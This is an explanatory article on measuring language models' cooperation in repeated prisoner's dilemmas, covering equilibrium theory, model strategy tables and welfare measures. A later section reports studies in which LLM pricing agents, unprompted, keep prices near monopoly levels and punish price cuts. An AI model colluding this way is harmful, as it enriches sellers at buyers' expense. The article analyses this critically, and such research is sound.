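| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% |

Four models switched from defection to cooperation when future rounds gave them a reason to cooperate. Llama cooperated in both cases. Llama and GPT-5 both have a rate of 100% in the right-hand column, but comparing it with the left-hand column shows that only GPT-5's looks like a response to incentives. The researchers chose settings that make the models' answers nearly deterministic, so the same answer 50 times out of 50 shows that a model responds consistently to one prompt, and doesn't count as 50 independent pieces of evidence.

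### Equilibrium and the known last round

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could earn more by changing only its own strategy. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

In a repeated game, a Nash equilibrium can rest on threats that a player would do worse by carrying out. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the match could reach, including points the strategies themselves would never lead to. For example, at a continuation probability of 0.8, two tit-for-tat players each expect 15 points from unbroken cooperation and can't do better by deviating, so they are in Nash equilibrium. But suppose one defects by mistake. Tit for tat then requires the other to retaliate, which starts an alternation worth 13.9 points to the retaliator,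 whereas overlooking the mistake would restore cooperation and be worth 15. The pair is therefore not in subgame-perfect equilibrium. Grim trigger avoids the problem if a defection by either player sets it off, as in the proof in *CoopEval*, because both players then defect for good and neither gains by cooperating alone.

For a match of known length, backward induction leads to the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which both players defect in every round, so CC is 0% and DD is 100%. The earlier the round, the more this reasoning requires a player to assume about its opponent. In the last round of ten, a player maximizing its own points defects whatever it believes about the other player. To defect in the ninth, it must expect the other to defect in the tenth no matter what happens in the ninth. In the eighth, it must also expect the other to have reasoned this way about the ninth, and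 so on back to the first round.

The argument also works when the length is random but has a known maximum, so the interpretation of a cooperation rate depends on exactly what the prompt contained. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects a mistake about this in its first version, which described matches of hidden length with a known upper limit. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium of such matches is constant defection, but the prompts did not include the horizon. The models cooperated in 89% to 95% of valid replies through round 15. This would have been far from equilibrium under the original description, but it may be equilibrium play when the end is unknown.

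### How likely the next round has to be

When the end is uncertain, the prospect of retaliation can make cooperation pay. Take a partner that plays grim trigger. A player that always cooperates with it expects to earn

R + δR + δ²R + … = R ÷ (1 − δ)

A player that defects now, and from then on, gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP ÷ (1 − δ)

Cooperation does at least as well when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

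δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. Defecting gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 points in each later round, so it brings no net gain if the expected number of later rounds is at least one. At δ = 0.5, that number is exactly one. Below the threshold, no other strategy can sustain constant cooperation either, because no punishment is harsher than permanent defection.

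### How likely a cooperative partner has to be

The payoff S doesn't appear in that condition, because a player facing grim trigger never has to cooperate alone. In practice the player doesn't know its partner's strategy. Suppose the partner plays either grim trigger or ALLD, and δ is 0.8. The player's expected points for the whole match are:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner plays ALLD |
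|---|---|---|
| **Player uses grim trigger** | 15 | 4 |
| **Player uses ALLD** | 9 | 5 |

Choosing grim trigger gains 6 points if the partner is cooperative and loses 1 if it isn't. If q is the probability of a cooperative partner, the risk is worth taking when 6q ≥ 1 − q, so q has to be at least 1/7, or about 14%. For other values of δ the same calculation gives (1 − δ) ÷ (3δ − 1):

| Continuation probability | Belief in a cooperative partner needed to cooperate |
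|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% |

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) uses this minimum belief to measure how well cooperation withstands doubt about the other player. It pools data from 15 papers, with 2,415 human participants. By their seventh match, participants opened with cooperation 49% of the time in games where mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium and 14% of the time where it couldn't. The threshold mattered, but about half of the opening moves above it were still defections. A model's defection at δ = 0.8 may therefore reflect a low estimate of the chance that its partner will cooperate, rather than a misjudgment of its incentives.

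### What high and low rates are consistent with

Above the threshold, mutual cooperation is one of many equilibria. By the folk theorem, when δ is high enough, almost any average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided the game can produce them and each player gets more than it could guarantee itself by always defecting.

With the usual payoffs, that means more than 1 point a round for each player. Steady cooperation qualifies, and so does strict alternation, at 2.5 points each. A lopsided match with no mutual cooperation at all can qualify too, provided neither player cooperates alone four or more times as often as the other. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium at every δ. Few combinations of rates are therefore inconsistent with equilibrium when the end is unknown and the future long enough:

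| Result | End unknown, δ high enough | Last round known |
|---|---|---|
| High mutual defection (DD) | Equilibrium, or a failure to coordinate on cooperation | Equilibrium |
| High mutual cooperation (CC) | Equilibrium if both players would punish defection | Not an equilibrium for players who only want points |
| Mostly one player cooperating alone | Equilibrium for some patterns, such as taking turns | Not an equilibrium |

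A high mutual defection (DD) rate is consistent with equilibrium play at any horizon, but it is weak evidence that the players reasoned their way to equilibrium. Two players might each be willing to cooperate indefinitely and still defect in every round because both defected in the first round as a precaution.

A high CC rate in a game with an unknown end is ambiguous for another reason. Two grim-trigger players and two ALLC players make the same moves as long as nobody defects, so both pairs have a CC rate of 100%. Only the grim-trigger pair can be in equilibrium, because a player facing ALLC could earn 5 points a round instead of 3 by defecting.

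### The strategies behind the rates

Pal and colleagues got around this by asking every model, as they did Llama, for its next move after each of the four possible outcomes. Together with the opening move, the answers define a memory-one strategy. In the table, the first letter of each outcome is the model's own move:

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
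| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

GPT-4o's answers match grim trigger. Claude's match the Forgiver strategy, which defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected. All five models always cooperate after mutual cooperation, so two copies of any one model would have a high CC rate in a long match, even though the models react differently to defection.

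The researchers tested whether each model's strategy was a Nash equilibrium by comparing what it earns against a copy of itself with what other strategies earn against it. They needed to check only the 32 memory-one strategies that never randomise, because if none of those does better, no strategy does. In a game that never ends, all five models' strategies were Nash equilibria and partner strategies. When each round had a 0.01 probability of being the last (δ = 0.99), so that matches averaged 100 rounds, four of the five still cooperated fully with a copy, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's were still Nash equilibria.

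Claude's strategy, Forgiver, narrowly fails to be an equilibrium when the match can end. Against ALLD, it cooperates once and gets nothing, defects in the next round, and then cooperates again because the last round was mutual defection. ALLD therefore scores 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, averaging 3, the same as under mutual cooperation. In an endless game this is a tie, and Forgiver counts as an equilibrium. If the match can end, getting the 5 before the 1 puts ALLD ahead by about 0.01 points per round at δ = 0.99. GPT-5's strategy has the same weakness. Gemini's strategy fails because it occasionally defects in the opening round, which affects the average over a finite game but not an endless one.

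Classifying strategies only as equilibria or not exaggerates such differences. Pal and colleagues also drew a million memory-one strategies at random, and at δ = 0.99 only 2% of them earned more against Claude's strategy than Claude's strategy earned against itself. The classification also depends on how much history the prompt includes. When the prompt described the last two rounds instead of one, in a practically endless game, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had partner strategies, but Gemini and Llama were not in equilibrium. Llama now cooperated too readily after defections.

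### Shorter futures and larger temptations

If models respond to incentives, their strategies should change when the incentives do. Pal and colleagues first added a sentence giving the probability that the interaction ends after each round, equivalent to δ values of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. As δ falls, a point-maximising player should become less tolerant of defection.

Claude's strategy was the same at every value of δ. At δ = 0.5, ALLD would average 3.67 points a round against it, and all of the million random strategies scored higher against Claude's strategy than it scored against itself. Llama almost always played grim trigger at every value, though it had been more forgiving before the prompt mentioned a stopping probability. Grim trigger is an equilibrium even at δ = 0.5, so Llama passed the equilibrium test at every value, but it did not respond to the size of the stopping probability,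 only to its mention.

GPT-5 did respond to the size of δ. After defecting on a cooperator, it returned to cooperation 86% of the time at δ = 0.99 and 18% at δ = 0.5. After mutual defection, it did so 100% and 64% of the time. Gemini opened with cooperation 98% of the time at δ = 0.99 but less than half the time at 0.5 (the paper's supplement gives both 20% and 46%). Yet neither model's strategy was a Nash equilibrium at any of the four values of δ. GPT-4o's was one at all but the lowest, though its behaviour after mutual defection varied with no clear pattern. Equilibrium play and responsiveness to incentives are evidently separate, since Llama showed only the first and GPT-5 and Gemini only the second.

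The mutual cooperation rate would not have shown GPT-5's adjustment to δ. At every δ, GPT-5 cooperated in at least 98% of opening moves and always cooperated after mutual cooperation, so two copies playing each other would have a mutual cooperation rate close to 100% whether δ was 0.99 or 0.5. Two copies of Claude, which didn't adjust at all, would also have a rate of 100%.

Pal and colleagues note that in Akata and colleagues' earlier experiments, GPT-4 defected in every round once it was told of a stopping probability, however small. Constant defection is an equilibrium, but a tiny chance of stopping gives a player hardly any reason to switch to it. GPT-4o did not behave this way.

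In another series the researchers varied the payoffs. Mutual cooperation earned 10 points and lone cooperation 0, while the temptation T was 10 + x and the punishment P was x. By the formula above, cooperation requires a δ of at least x ÷ 10. Larger values of x therefore require a longer future, but the game's length was described in the prompt only as "several rounds".

Gemini opened with cooperation 46 times in 50 at x = 1 and 5 times in 50 at x = 9. At x = 9 it always cooperated after mutual cooperation and never after any other outcome. Two copies playing each other would both open with cooperation in only about 1% of matches and would soon settle into permanent mutual defection in the rest. Their DD rate would be close to 100% in a long match, even though either copy would have kept cooperating if both had opened with cooperation.

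GPT-5 also became less forgiving as x rose. After a lone cooperation, Llama cooperated 43 times in 50 at x = 1, 5 times at x = 5 and 22 times at x = 8, with no steady trend. Claude played Forgiver at every value of x from 0 to 9. In a long match, ALLD (always defecting) would average 5 + x points a round against Forgiver, which is more than the 10 points from cooperation once x passes 5.

### Ten rounds with a known end

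Pal and colleagues ran ten-round matches with a known end, playing each of the 15 possible pairings once, including each model against a copy of itself. Only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. When they ran the same pairings with a prompt that said the interaction would last "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated in every round.

The average CC rate over the 15 matches was 100% with the open end and 96.7% with the known end, where the equilibrium value is 0%. Announcing the end completely changed GPT-5's last move, even though the average barely fell.

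Pal and colleagues conclude that the other four models do not apply backward induction. The models' failure is more basic, because they cooperated even in the last round, where defecting takes no induction. Not all of them can have missed that defection scores higher when no rounds follow, since Claude and GPT-4o defected in all 50 single-round games. The tenth round of ten has the same choice and the same payoffs, but it came after nine rounds of mutual cooperation. These models may have been returning the other player's cooperation or simply continuing the pattern.

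It's also unclear how hard the models were trying to earn points. The prompt described the final reward as the total number of points but included no instruction to maximise it. When the researchers added one in a separate test, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defected almost all the time. The models also had to answer with a single letter and no explanation. The paper lists a reasoning setting only for GPT-5, which was set to high.

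GPT-5 took just the first step of backward induction by defecting only in the last round. This is a best reply to tit for tat, because it earns 32 points, while cooperating throughout or defecting in the last two rounds earns 30. But two copies of GPT-5 playing each other earn 28 points each, and either could earn 30 by defecting one round earlier. The newer models Affonso tested divide similarly between those that stop cooperating in the tenth round and those that keep cooperating.

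A high CC rate before a known end can be consistent with rational play. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson proved in 1982 that fully rational players may cooperate until near the end if each thinks there is some chance that the other is a tit-for-tat player. This result doesn't justify cooperating in the last round, where defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

### One round against many

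*CoopEval* compares single-round and repeated play across a wider range of recent models. Its six players are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each played every other player and a copy of itself, with three repetitions. The prompt labelled the moves A0 and A1 and gave the aim as "to maximize your total points". The model stated a probability for each move, and the program used those probabilities to draw one at random. In the repeated version, the prompt also stated an 80% chance of another round and listed the outcomes of the last three rounds.

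The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, for which the threshold is again 0.5. The belief needed at δ = 0.8 rises from 1/7 to 1/4 because the potential gain from cooperating is smaller relative to the potential loss. Players that remember only three rounds can still use grim trigger by defecting whenever any of those rounds was not mutual cooperation, because each round of punishment then leads to another.

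The average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma was 1.097 points in single-round games and 1.770 points a round in repeated ones. With these payoffs, the average is always 1 plus the average cooperation rate, so cooperation rose from 9.7% to 77%. The CC rate can't be calculated from the average payoff, because R + P equals T + S, but by the limits given earlier it must lie between 54% and 77% in the repeated games. The researchers always ran 15 rounds of each repeated game and weighted each round by the chance of reaching it, so early rounds count more, and the first counts for about a fifth.

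GPT-4o accounts for most of the cooperation in single-round games. It cooperated about half the time, while the newer models almost always defected. Its cooperation may not reflect generosity, since in some of its written reasoning it recognised that one move was better whatever the other player did, but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". In Pal and colleagues' single-round test, where it had to name one move, it never cooperated.

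The type of game and the instruction to maximise points help explain why these models defected almost universally when other studies found models generous. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), cited in *CoopEval*, found older models more forgiving than people, but they studied repeated games, where a player can cooperate out of self-interest. The instruction turns a single round into a test of whether the model can identify the better move, and a model that cooperates has failed to do what it was told. Without the instruction, Llama cooperated in all 50 of Pal and colleagues' single-round games, but three of their other models never cooperated, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation for defection. It also doesn't explain the rise to 77%, because the repeated games included the same instruction.

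Within repeated play, the length of the future made little difference. In additional runs, the average payoffs imply cooperation rates of 86% at δ = 0.7 and 84% at δ = 0.9, compared with 77% at δ = 0.8. The belief needed to justify cooperation falls from 43% at δ = 0.7 to 11% at δ = 0.9, which should have increased cooperation if it had any effect. All three values of δ are above 0.5, so the runs don't test whether the models would stop cooperating when cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. These results, and the fact that Claude and Llama didn't respond to the stopping probability, suggest that models respond much more reliably to the difference between one round and many than to the difference between a short future and a long one.

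The models' stated reasons fit the equilibrium interpretation. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to classify the written reasoning, and the most common justifications for cooperating were the player's own payoff and strategic equilibrium. But a model told to maximise points is likely to mention points, whatever determined its choice.

*CoopEval* cites two 2025 studies as linking reasoning to less cooperation: *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, by Li and Shirado, and *Corrupted by Reasoning*, in which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe reasoning models as free-riders in public goods games. If cooperation rates reflect the pursuit of points, better reasoning should lower them in a single round but could just as well raise them in a repeated game at δ = 0.8.

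In *CoopEval*'s experiments, reasoning made little difference in either single rounds or repeated play. Gemini 3 Flash earned 1.77 points a round in repeated play with and without reasoning. The researchers speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models. If they are right, switching reasoning off does not remove what a model learned from that text, so comparing the two modes will understate how much reasoning has changed cooperation.

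## Mutual cooperation as a measure of welfare

Two players who defect in every round can be in equilibrium, yet each earns 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would earn if both cooperated. Equilibrium play therefore does not guarantee high payoffs, and many readers care more about payoffs than about equilibrium. If companies let language models bargain or trade for them, a high rate of mutual cooperation seems to mean that both companies will gain.

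CC can serve as a measure of welfare because mutual cooperation gives the pair its highest joint payoff whenever 2R > T + S. With the usual payoffs, the two players together earn 6 points from mutual cooperation, 5 when one defects on the other and 2 from mutual defection. CC is therefore the share of rounds in which the pair reaches the best joint result, which economists call the social optimum. The rate needs no conversion when papers use different payoffs. Both players earn R in each round of mutual cooperation, so neither can produce a high CC rate by exploiting the other.

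CC is a better measure of welfare when it is high. At a CC of 90%, the average payoff per player is between 2.8 points a round (if the remaining rounds are all mutual defection) and 2.95 (if exactly one player defects in each of them). At a CC of 10%, the average can be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.55. The range is wide because CC counts a round as zero whether the pair earns 5 points, when one player defects, or 2, when both do.

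Pairs with the same high mutual cooperation rate (CC) can still earn different combined scores. In Pal and colleagues' ten-round matches, GPT-5 defected in the last round, and CC was 90% whether its partner was a different model or a copy of itself. The pair scored 59 of a possible 60 points with the different model and 56 with the copy.

### The average payoff

The obvious alternative is to report what the players earned. The average payoff follows from two of the rates. Let c be the cooperation rate averaged over both players. Since c equals CC plus half the share of rounds with unilateral defection, that share is 2(c − CC), and DD is 1 − 2c + CC. The two players average R in a round of mutual cooperation, P in a round of mutual defection and half of T + S in a round of unilateral defection. The average payoff per player and round is therefore:

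R × CC + P × (1 − 2c + CC) + (T + S) × (c − CC)

= P + c(T + S − 2P) + CC(R + P − T − S)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this comes to 1 + 3c − CC, the relation used earlier to work out CC from payoffs. At a given cooperation rate, then, more mutual cooperation makes the players worse off. For CC to rise while c stays the same, two rounds of unilateral defection must be replaced by one round of mutual cooperation and one of mutual defection. The pair then earns 6 + 2 = 8 points from those two rounds instead of 5 + 5 = 10.

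The four sets of matches with a 50% cooperation rate show how much this matters:

| Matches | CC | Average payoff | Player 1's and player 2's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play at random | 25% | 2.25 | 2.25 and 2.25 |
| Strict alternation | 0% | 2.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| ALLC against ALLD | 0% | 2.5 | 0 and 5 |
| Half the matches all CC, half all DD | 50% | 2.0 | 2 and 2 |

Ranking these by CC gives the reverse of their ranking by average payoff. The mixture has the most mutual cooperation but the lowest average payoff, because it also has the most mutual defection.

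With the usual payoffs, we can also write the average payoff in terms of the two mutual rates, as 2.5 + 0.5 × CC − 1.5 × DD. A change in DD affects the average payoff three times as much as an equal change in CC, so DD is the first rate to check when judging welfare. For example, two players who cooperate mutually in 70% of rounds and defect mutually in the other 30% average 2.4 points each per round. This is slightly less than the 2.5 points averaged by two players who take turns defecting and never cooperate mutually.

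### When the cooperation rate is enough

The weight on CC depends on the payoffs, and studies of language models use several sets:

| T, R, P, S | Where they appear | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | Most studies | 1 + 3c − CC |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | The 100-round human data | 1 + 2c |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | *CoopEval* | 1 + c |
| 10, 8, 5, 0 | Akata and colleagues | 5 + 3 × CC |
| 7, 3, 1, 0 | The usual payoffs with a larger temptation | 1 + 5c − 3 × CC |

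When T + S = R + P, the CC term is zero and welfare depends only on the cooperation rate. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, each cooperative move lowers the player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does. Each cooperative move therefore adds 2 points to the joint total, whether or not the two players cooperate in the same rounds.

The formula matches the human data that *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* uses for comparison. People who played 100 rounds with a fixed partner cooperated 56.1% of the time, and people whose partners changed cooperated 28.5% of the time. The formula gives 100 × (1 + 2 × 0.561) = 212.2 points for the first group and 157.0 for the second, which are also the reported averages. Qwen, which cooperated in every round with a copy of itself, earned 300 points, the most that both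 players can earn at once.

Akata and colleagues' payoffs produce the opposite result. Two players who take turns defecting average 5 points each, the same as under mutual defection, so unilateral cooperation doesn't raise the joint total. In this game the CC rate is a perfect measure of welfare, and the average cooperation rate adds no further information. When T is 7, however, mutual cooperation isn't the social optimum, because taking turns defecting pays more.

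### The gap between achieved and best possible welfare

An average payoff of 2.5 is good in one game and poor in another. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, a benchmark of 24 games that mix shared and conflicting interests, put the games on one scale with an efficiency gap:

gap = (W* − W) ÷ (W* − W_ref)

Here W is the players' combined payoff per round, W* is the highest combined payoff the game allows, and W_ref is a baseline set for each game. The gap is 0 when the players do as well as possible and 1 when they do no better than the baseline.

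If mutual defection is the baseline, the gap with the usual payoffs is 25% for strict alternation and for ALLC against ALLD, 37.5% for random play and 50% for the mixture. The gap equals 1 − c when T + S = R + P, and 1 − CC with Akata and colleagues' payoffs. In *CoopEval*, moving from single rounds to repeated play reduced the gap from 90% to 23%.

The gap can also be calculated when the two players have different payoffs, whereas the formula for the average assumes they have the same ones. In Flood and Dresher's series, Alchian and Williams together earned 105 cents. They would have earned 150 from constant mutual cooperation and 50 from constant mutual defection, so their gap was 45%.

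However, the gap depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If random play is the baseline, the gap for strict alternation rises from 25% to 67%, although the players' payoffs are unchanged. Readers therefore need to know the baseline to judge from the gap how well the players did.

Xie and colleagues combine several measures to score their models. For a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a model's behaviour score gives equal weight to its cooperation rate, the mutual cooperation rate, its payoff relative to the best possible, and how rarely it exploits a cooperator. The score for ten rounds leaves out mutual cooperation and deducts marks for switching between moves. Two models that took turns defecting would therefore lose marks, even though they would earn more than two random players.

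Neither the average payoff nor the gap depends on how the players divide their earnings. Strict alternation gives each player an average of 2.5 points a round, while ALLC gets 0 against ALLD and ALLD gets 5. The total is the same in both cases, but the owner of the ALLC agent would prefer alternation. A paper can show how the earnings were divided by reporting both players' payoffs.

### Cooperation that costs more than it brings in

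Players or institutions sometimes pay for incentives to make others cooperate, and cooperation rates don't include that expense. In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) studied this by simulating populations of 50 players who play single rounds against each other and tend to copy those who earn more. The payoffs are T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. Since T + S = R + P, the average payoff from the game equals the cooperation rate, and any difference between cooperation and welfare comes from the incentives.

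In one version, some of the cooperators give up 1 point to punish a defector after the round. If the punishment takes 3 points from the defector, the pair loses 4 points. Each extra cooperative move adds 1 point to the total, so the punishment has to bring about four of them to make up that loss. A reward that takes 1 point from the giver and gives 3 to the recipient adds 2 points to the total. Han and colleagues found that punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward, but reward usually produced higher welfare. As punishment took more points from the defector for each point the punisher gave up, cooperation tended to rise while welfare fell.

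They also modelled an outside institution that funds the incentives, and subtracted its spending from the players' payoffs to measure welfare. Rewards and punishments of equal efficiency led to the same level of cooperation, but welfare was positive over a much wider range of settings with rewards. Welfare didn't always rise with cooperation. When each point the institution spent added only 0.7 points to a cooperator's payoff, welfare was highest at a cooperation rate of about 50%. When each point spent took 3 points from a defector, welfare was highest at about 80%. In both cases, stronger incentives would have raised cooperation further but lowered welfare.

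Part of the advantage of peer rewards is built into the model. If a reward gives the recipient more points than the giver loses, two players who reward each other both end up with more than R. The result for punishment doesn't have this weakness, since punishment reduces the players' total points whatever values the modeller chooses. Two later papers, *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) and *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026), make maximising welfare the objective, on the grounds that earlier models of incentives overlooked it.

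In the ordinary iterated game, a player can punish only by defecting, and the payoffs already include the resulting losses to both sides. But a researcher who adds fines or paid enforcement to a game between language models should subtract their cost before presenting a higher mutual cooperation (CC) rate as an improvement.

### People outside the game

So far, welfare has meant the sum of the two players' payoffs. The most serious objection to CC as a welfare measure is that, like this sum, it leaves out everyone other than the two players.

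In an example from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource, such as network capacity. Each receives a share in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid. The whole resource is worth 2 to either agent. In equilibrium both bid 0.5, so each gets half the resource, worth 1, and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half and earns 0.9.

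When the prompt told the agents to maximise their payoff in the current round only, their bids converged on the equilibrium. Another prompt gave them ten rounds and explained that they would both profit from lower bids. It suggested that they bid well below the equilibrium to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish high ones. With this prompt the agents came close to the highest possible sum of their payoffs, which Yao and colleagues call the social welfare solution.

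Mutual cooperation between the bidders makes the seller worse off. When both agents bid 0.1, the seller's revenue, which is the sum of the bids, falls from 1.0 to 0.2. The bidders together gain the 0.8 that the seller loses, and the value of the resource does not change. Yao and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that fairness is central to their cooperation, but this is fairness between the bidders. In the reasoning they print, an agent considers its own profit and its opponent's but not the seller's revenue.

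Outsiders can also lose more than the players gain. In a second game from the same paper, two agents choose quantities, and the more they choose in total, the worse the price becomes for both. They began at the equilibrium of 5 units each, and by the fifth round both had cut back to 3.75. This raised each agent's payoff from 25 to 28.1, a combined gain of 6.25. The paper doesn't report the effect on the other side of the market, but in a standard market with straight-line supply or demand, the surplus on that side is half the square of the total quantity, so it falls from 50 to 28.1. Other people therefore lose about three and a half times what the agents gain.

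### Sellers that keep prices high

This objection matters most in practice for pricing. Competing sellers face something close to a prisoner's dilemma, where keeping prices high is cooperation and undercutting is defection. Economists use the same terms. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, which studies learning algorithms simpler than language models, reports in its abstract that the sellers punish a price cut for a while and then make a "gradual return to cooperation".

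Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. The agents could not communicate, and the prompts asked for long-run profit without mentioning collusion. Prices still settled above the competitive level, and under one of the two prompts the agents' combined profit was close to a monopolist's. The agents tended to answer a price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several periods, much as a reciprocal player answers a defection. In a later version, they report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 and note that several airlines have recently adopted generative AI tools for pricing.

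*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the setup to four sellers and small models from four developers. If all four sellers charge the monopoly price of 2.05, one that cuts its price to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduces each rival's to 0.08. Markets made up only of Claude agents still captured 79% of the extra profit available from a monopoly, compared with 72% for Gemini markets and 24% for DeepSeek markets.

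Lee also gives the formula for the buyers' surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay. This surplus falls from 1.02 per period at the competitive equilibrium price of 1.33 to 0.36 at the monopoly price, so the buyers lose 0.66 while the sellers together gain 0.48.

These figures allow a comparison of what full cooperation does in four games:

| Game | Change caused by cooperation | Players' joint gain | Outsiders' gain | Total |
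|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, usual payoffs | From mutual defection to mutual cooperation | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Bidding for a resource | Bids fall from 0.5 to 0.1 | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Choosing quantities | Quantities fall from 5 to 3.75 | +6.25 | −21.9 | −15.6 |
| Pricing with four sellers | Prices rise from 1.33 to 2.05 | +0.48 | −0.66 | −0.18 |

The rows use different units, but the signs of the gains are comparable. In all four games the players would record perfect cooperation and a higher joint payoff, but the total rises only in the prisoner's dilemma.

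Some cooperation in Lee's markets did not even help the sellers. Every Gemini agent opened at a price of 3.00, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets the price stayed there. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, and a measure based on whether anyone undercut would rate these markets as fully cooperative. But by Lee's formulas, each seller earned 0.03 per period, less than half the competitive profit, and the buyers' surplus fell to 0.02.

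Buyers benefit when sellers find it harder to cooperate on high prices. The model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) implies that high prices are harder to sustain when sellers differ in patience, because the less patient seller has more to gain from undercutting. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that prices also depend on how companies set up their agents. Agents that chose a price every period after seeing their rivals' past prices could keep prices high. Agents that only occasionally revised a range of possible prices, using a summary of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price when they played each other.

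Benchmark designers have to decide in each task whether cooperation is desirable. Xie and colleagues reward a model for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In their auction, where four bidders may be allowed to talk before bidding, they penalise a model for the bidders' joint gain over competitive bidding. But the same auction score rewards a model for bidding below its true valuation and for the number of rounds a cartel lasts without a defection, so it both penalises and rewards a model for taking part in a successful, stable cartel.

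### When the players' sum is the right measure

The sum of the players' payoffs is still a correct measure of welfare when the game affects nobody else. For example, two companies' agents might agree on when each will use a shared machine, with no effect on customers or suppliers. The abstract prisoner's dilemma is also such a game, because the players' points are not taken from anyone else. In these games the average payoff measures total welfare exactly, and if 2R > T + S, a CC rate near 100% guarantees that welfare is close to the maximum.

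Readers can go wrong when they apply this result to settings where the players' choices affect other people. In the story that gave the game its name, for example, two guilty prisoners cooperate by staying silent, which harms the public. A prompt that lists only the two players' points gives a model no outsider to consider, so a high CC rate in that game does not show whether the model would join a cartel.

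Two small models appear in both Affonso's cooperation games and Lee's markets. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated far more often than GPT-5 Nano in the games. As a seller, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept prices near the monopoly level in 17 of 20 markets, whereas GPT-5 Nano's markets earned no extra profit on average. This is consistent with the idea that cooperative models collude as sellers, but two models are too few to establish it. GPT-5 Nano's buyers were also no better off, because prices in 14 of its 20 markets drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, well above the monopoly price.

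## The rates compared with human players

A company that lets Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 Nano set its prices is often replacing a person. Whether its market becomes more collusive depends on how the model compares with that person. We can make that comparison with a human baseline, but not with equilibrium theory or the joint payoff. If people cooperate in 60% of rounds of some game and a model in 30%, it would be a mistake to expect the model to act like the employee it replaced.

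Researchers who use models as stand-ins for experimental participants need the human baseline even more. Recruiting and paying people is slow and expensive, so a model that played as they do would be a cheap substitute. A model that cooperates more often than people do is as unsuitable for this purpose as one that cooperates less often.

Comparing the models with people is difficult because people's cooperation rates vary from game to game at least as much as the models' do.

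### Payoffs, horizon and experience

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 undergraduates at New York University play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with a randomly drawn partner for each game. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12. The researchers varied only the reward R and the continuation probability δ:

| δ | R | First round, first game | First round, all games | All rounds, first game | All rounds, all games |
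|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 34% | 10% | 28% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 54% | 19% | 40% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 57% | 39% | 41% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 34% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 37% | 61% | 26% | 59% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 57% | 85% | 56% | 76% |

Over all games, the share of students who opened with cooperation ranged from 10% to 85%. In the first game it ranged only from 34% to 57%, so most of the spread came with experience. At R = 40, cooperation fell with experience when δ = 0.5 and rose when δ = 0.75.

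Mutual cooperation can't be an equilibrium in the first row's game, but it can in all the others. In that game, opening cooperation fell from 29% in games that began within the first ten rounds of the session to 6% in games that began after about 110 rounds. Over the same period, opening cooperation rose from 47% to 71% in the three combinations where cooperating can be worthwhile even if a player thinks the partner is less than 50% likely to be cooperative.

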